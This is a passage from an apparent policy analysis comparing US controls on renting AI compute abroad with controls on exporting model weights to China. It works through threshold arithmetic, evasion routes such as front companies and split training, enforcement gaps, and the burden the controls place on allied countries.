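| The 20,000 H200s that Moonshot reportedly used | 316 million | Yes | 6.1 × 10^25 | Only after nearly five months |
| ByteDance's planned 36,000 B200s in Malaysia | 1.3 billion | Yes | 2.5 × 10^26 | Yes |

Training in 8 bits could roughly double the operations on the newer chips. That would change the answer only for the H200s, which would then pass 10^26 within the 90 days.

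In the hard-drive case, whether the compute control would apply depends on the type of chip, which the reporters didn't give. The H100's predecessor, the A100, has a TPP of about 4,990. That is above 4,800, the level at which a chip counts as advanced under ECCN 3A090.a, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). With exactly 300 servers of eight A100s each, the rental would have been just under the 2026 threshold, and one more server would have put it over.

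### Just below the compute threshold

Suppose a Beijing lab rents 758 H100s, the most it can have without exceeding 12,000,000 TPP, and trains a single model on them for a year. The training run would use about 9.5 × 10^24 operations. Reaching 10^26 would take more than ten years, so the old weight control would also have missed the model.

The lab could train a useful model in a year on those chips. DeepSeek reported that training V3, the base model for its January 2025 release R1, took about 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800s, which compute as fast as H100s but exchange data more slowly. At that rate, the lab could train a model of V3's size in about five months. V3 was among the best open models at the end of 2024, though it is far from the best now.

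A weight control would need a threshold of about 9 × 10^24 operations to cover the year-long run, or about 2 × 10^24 to cover a 90-day run on the same chips.

Many ordinary models lie above these levels. Epoch AI, a research group, had identified more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 operations by mid-2025, and the number must be much larger now. Nobody has a reliable count above 2 × 10^24, because companies rarely report the training of smaller private models. That threshold would cover a model the size of Apertus, which Swiss public institutions released in 2025. Apertus has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations. The 2025 rule would have exempted Apertus because it is open, but with such a threshold, a private model of the same size for a bank or a hospital group would have needed an export licence.

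Regulators have had reasons to raise thresholds. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold for models with systemic risk from 10^25 to 10^26 operations. A weight control that covered models below the compute threshold would instead need a lower threshold, closer to the 10^23 operations that, according to Gomes in *The Open Weight Paradox*, the European Commission uses as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose.

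A lower threshold would also add very few models that needed a licence if BIS kept some form of its 2025 exemption for closed models less powerful than the best published one. Kimi K3 is now free to download, and a lab with 758 H100s is unlikely to train anything better. BIS could drop the exemption, but it would then have to explain why it was controlling private models worse than ones anyone can download.

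### Where the compute control stops

The clearest gap in the compute control is inside the United States. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, points out that Chinese companies may legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The compute control doesn't cover this use, but weights trained there would already be subject to the EAR, so adding them to the control list would be enough to require a licence to send them to Beijing. BIS could also enforce the licence requirement more easily than in Malaysia, because it can demand records from the data centre and the government can prosecute its operators.

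Congress may instead close this gap by controlling remote access to compute. According to Tang and Tran, the Remote Access Security Act aims to clarify that some foreign use of computing power in the United States falls under export control law. If it passes, BIS could require a licence for the rental, and a weight control would again be a backstop.

A compute control also misses models trained before November 2026, while Chinese companies could still lawfully rent computing power abroad. It does not apply to weights that already exist, but a weight control could cover any that are still outside China.

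A weight control would probably come too late to stop most Chinese labs from taking home the weights they trained on rented compute abroad. A lab whose provider doesn't get a licence by 17 February 2027 has a strong reason to collect its files before the service ends, so the compute control may itself be causing labs to move weights home this winter. BIS will learn about some of these labs when their providers apply for licences, but a provider that drops its Chinese customers instead has no such reason to tell BIS who they were.

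The third situation is a rental in which the lab hides who it is. The compute control requires a licence only if the person supplying or transferring the chips has "knowledge" of the Chinese customer. A lab using a convincing Malaysian front company could deceive a provider that had checked properly, and the provider would have broken no rule. A weight control would apply to the lab itself, which knows where it is headquartered. This is a real legal difference, but BIS would still have to find out about the lab. Once it did, it could warn the provider, which would then need a licence for later transactions. The weight control would mainly add a legal charge against the lab for what it had already done.

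BIS would know much more about a rental it had licensed. When BIS (2026) eased its policy on H200 exports to China in January, it required applicants to list remote users. It could ask data centres that want to serve Chinese companies for similar lists, and make each licence conditional on the weights staying in the data centre. The data centre would have to accept that condition to get its chips, so BIS wouldn't need a general weight control for these customers.

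The exemption for commercial recommender systems is harder to police. ByteDance could rent a large cluster to choose videos for TikTok users and then use it to train a language model. The monitoring software that Ansari describes would be less helpful, because a recommender is also an AI model that needs training. BIS would at least know of a cluster that size and could question its owner. But using the chips for a language model would already fall outside the exemption, so the weight control would again add a second offence.

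A lab could rent from several unconnected data centres, staying under the threshold at each. Morrison Foerster notes that links between sites can be digital, so the compute control might apply if the lab joined them into one system. It is less clear whether it would apply if the lab joined them with its own software and the providers knew nothing about each other. The slow links would make ordinary training inefficient, but reinforcement learning suits this arrangement better. Four sites could generate answers to problems while a fifth trained the model on the good ones.

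The lab would need to run eleven sites just under the threshold for a year to perform 10^26 operations. With fewer sites, the old weight control would have missed the model too. BIS would have trouble noticing the training run, since no provider would need a licence or see more than its own share of the work. Ansari adds that software for recognising AI training becomes less accurate when a customer spreads the work over several providers.

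Some Chinese training is out of reach of both controls in practice. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. At the 1.4 kilowatts per chip assumed earlier for an H200, that would be about a million chips. Part of their evidence is that China records importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan records exporting to China. Some of that gap arises because China counts goods by where they were made. The category also includes ordinary servers, but Nanos and colleagues infer that many were AI servers because those coming through Indonesia and Malaysia had average prices of $350,000 to $450,000. The inference is reasonable, though the total relies on private data that the firm sells. If the total is even roughly right, Chinese labs can train large models at home without moving weights across a border.

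### Leaving the weights abroad

A weight control also achieves little if the lab doesn't need the weights in China. The Beijing lab could leave its model on the Malaysian servers and let people in China use it over the network. BIS has traditionally not treated that kind of remote use as an export.

A lab could serve a small group of users from rented chips abroad at little extra cost. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, a server with eight H100s, enough for a trillion-weight model in 4 bits, costs about $140,000 a year. The lab would also have to pay for chips if it ran the model at home, so the extra cost could be close to nothing. Light takes more than 40 milliseconds to travel from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur and back through optical fibre, and real connections are slower, but a person waiting several seconds for an answer would hardly notice the delay.

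The compute control now covers running models as well as training them, so it would catch a mass-market service. Suppose the lab stays just under the threshold, its model uses 100 billion weights for each token, and the chips achieve 10 per cent of their peak speed, since generating text uses them less efficiently than training does. The chips would produce about 375,000 tokens per second, enough to serve 7,500 people at 50 tokens per second each. A company that wants an audience the size of Doubao's, which has 324 million monthly users, needs a licence or has to run the model in China.

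Before November 2026, there was no limit on renting chips abroad, so a lab could have avoided the old weight control by renting as many as it could afford. The compute control makes a weight control more useful because it is now harder to serve China without moving the weights.

The lab would also depend on its cloud provider, which could cut off its access under pressure from the US government. The lab could prepare by keeping an encrypted copy of the weights with a provider in another country, but it would then have to find enough chips there to run the model.

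Sensitive data is a more serious obstacle. China reportedly bans moving private data abroad, so a Shanghai bank could not send customers' records to a model in Malaysia. A Chinese lab might keep its best model abroad for public questions and run a weaker one at home for clients like the bank. Armed forces would have even stronger reasons to want the weights. They could not send classified plans to a foreign server, and a drone or submarine may have no connection to one.

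The Bureau of Industry and Security justifies the November rule by citing military and intelligence uses, including better weapons of mass destruction and conventional weapons, cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms, and disinformation. A weight control could hinder weapons designers, who would probably want to run the model on their own closed network. It would do much less about espionage or disinformation, since the people responsible already work over the internet and often prefer foreign servers.

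A lab can also bring much of a model's capability to China without exporting its weights. It could have the model in Malaysia write ten billion tokens of worked answers and use them to train a smaller model in Beijing. The 758 H100s in the example could generate that text in a working day. At four bytes per token, it would come to 40 gigabytes, which a 1-gigabit-per-second connection can carry in under six minutes. The smaller model might be noticeably worse than the original, but it would run on Chinese chips, on a closed network.

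AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of the article by Nanos and colleagues, reports their view that Chinese labs may instead train at home and run their models overseas. A control on weights entering China would not affect a lab that did this, because its weights would be leaving the country. The compute control would still apply if the lab used more than 12,000,000 TPP abroad, so the lab would have to get a licence, keep its service under that threshold, or publish the weights and let foreign companies run them.

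### Is a second layer worth having?

American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls Balancing National Security and AI Innovation* discusses two bipartisan bills. The Remote Access Security Act would have let the government control remote access to compute, and the Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Critical Exports Act would have let BIS control exports of certain AI systems. The think tank expected both bills to make it harder for adversaries to develop military equipment and AI, but also to slow American innovation.

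The best argument for having both controls is that one can work when the other fails, but this holds only if they fail for different reasons. Training in the United States avoids the compute control, but a weight control would still apply in full. Publishing the weights avoids a weight control but doesn't help a lab that can't rent enough chips to train a model. A false identity makes both controls hard to enforce, and a small enough rental is below both thresholds. Since hiding behind another company is one of the main ways to evade the compute control, adding a weight control provides less protection than it appears to.

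Opponents of weight controls argue that governments should concentrate on hardware. Gomes doubts that any one country's restrictions can contain weights, because they are so easy to copy. He is writing about published models, where many people hold copies. A private model is easier to contain if its owner wants to contain it, but in this case the owner is the Beijing lab, which wants to make a copy. His argument therefore applies about as strongly to the lab's model as to published ones.

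Ansari also favours hardware but warns that the opportunity won't last, because it depends on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips. Chinese production was already improving in early 2025. *Silent Saboteurs* (Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen, 2025) cites a press report, based on anonymous sources, that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had raised the share of usable chips on its line for Huawei's Ascend processors from 20 to 40 per cent.

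The 2025 weight control covered foreign-made weights only through US authority over the chips, so it would weaken along with that authority. If a Malaysian data centre replaced its Nvidia chips with Chinese ones outside US jurisdiction, BIS would lose authority over both the rental and the weights. A weight control would outlast US authority over chips only if it had some other legal basis.

A second layer would also cost money, though the compute control has already imposed much of the expense. According to press reports that Nanos and colleagues cite, Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries named in the rule, and banks paused loans for related projects. AIAIAI.FYI gives the firm's estimate that $12.58 billion of AI cloud business has been delayed or cancelled since the rule. Some of the delayed business may go ahead later, and the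 estimate comes from a single firm.

Data centres now have to find out who owns their Chinese customers, and they could use the same checks to comply with a weight control. The new burden would be liability for what those customers do with their files. The 758-chip customer pays about $13 million a year at $2 per chip per hour. Many providers would give that up rather than risk losing their own supply of chips.

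### The burden on other countries

The list of partner countries in the 2025 weight control included some EU members but not others. A developer in Paris could have sent covered weights to a German company without a licence, but not to an Austrian or Polish one. Goujon and colleagues criticised the rule as a whole for splitting the EU's internal market, and noted that it gave second-tier countries no way to reach the first tier.

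Most of the complaints at the time were about chips. SIA (2025), the American semiconductor industry's association, objected to a worldwide licensing regime with country quotas that covered mainstream products regardless of their use or the size of the cluster. Its members sell those products and stood to lose a lot of business. The objection to worldwide licensing also applies to weights, but it is weaker at a threshold of 10^26, which few developers outside the United States and China could reach. A threshold of 2 × 10^24 would affect many more universities and companies in countries that pose no particular threat.

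Hoefer (2025), in *AI Export Controls Need A Touch-Up, Not An Overhaul*, warned that very broad controls could push allies to develop AI separately and leave the US government knowing less about where models were going. He preferred strict limits on models for military use or surveillance and easier export of medical and scientific ones. This approach would spare a Swiss hospital group from the strict limits, but it is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, which can help with both medicine and weapons.

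BIS could avoid most of this burden by requiring a licence only when the weights go to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country. The November rule already uses that test for computing power. The test would cover Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries, but not an intermediary with no visible connection to China.

The compute control also burdens other countries, mainly local owners of data centres in the five countries where advanced chips now need a licence. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that BIS published no country-by-country evidence for its choice of countries. It also asks how much of the suspected diversion BIS could have stopped by enforcing existing rules. A weight control limited to Chinese recipients would not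 require a Malaysian bank to get a licence for its own chips or models. But if a Malaysian data centre rented chips to a Chinese lab, BIS would still rely on that data centre to find out what happened to the weights.
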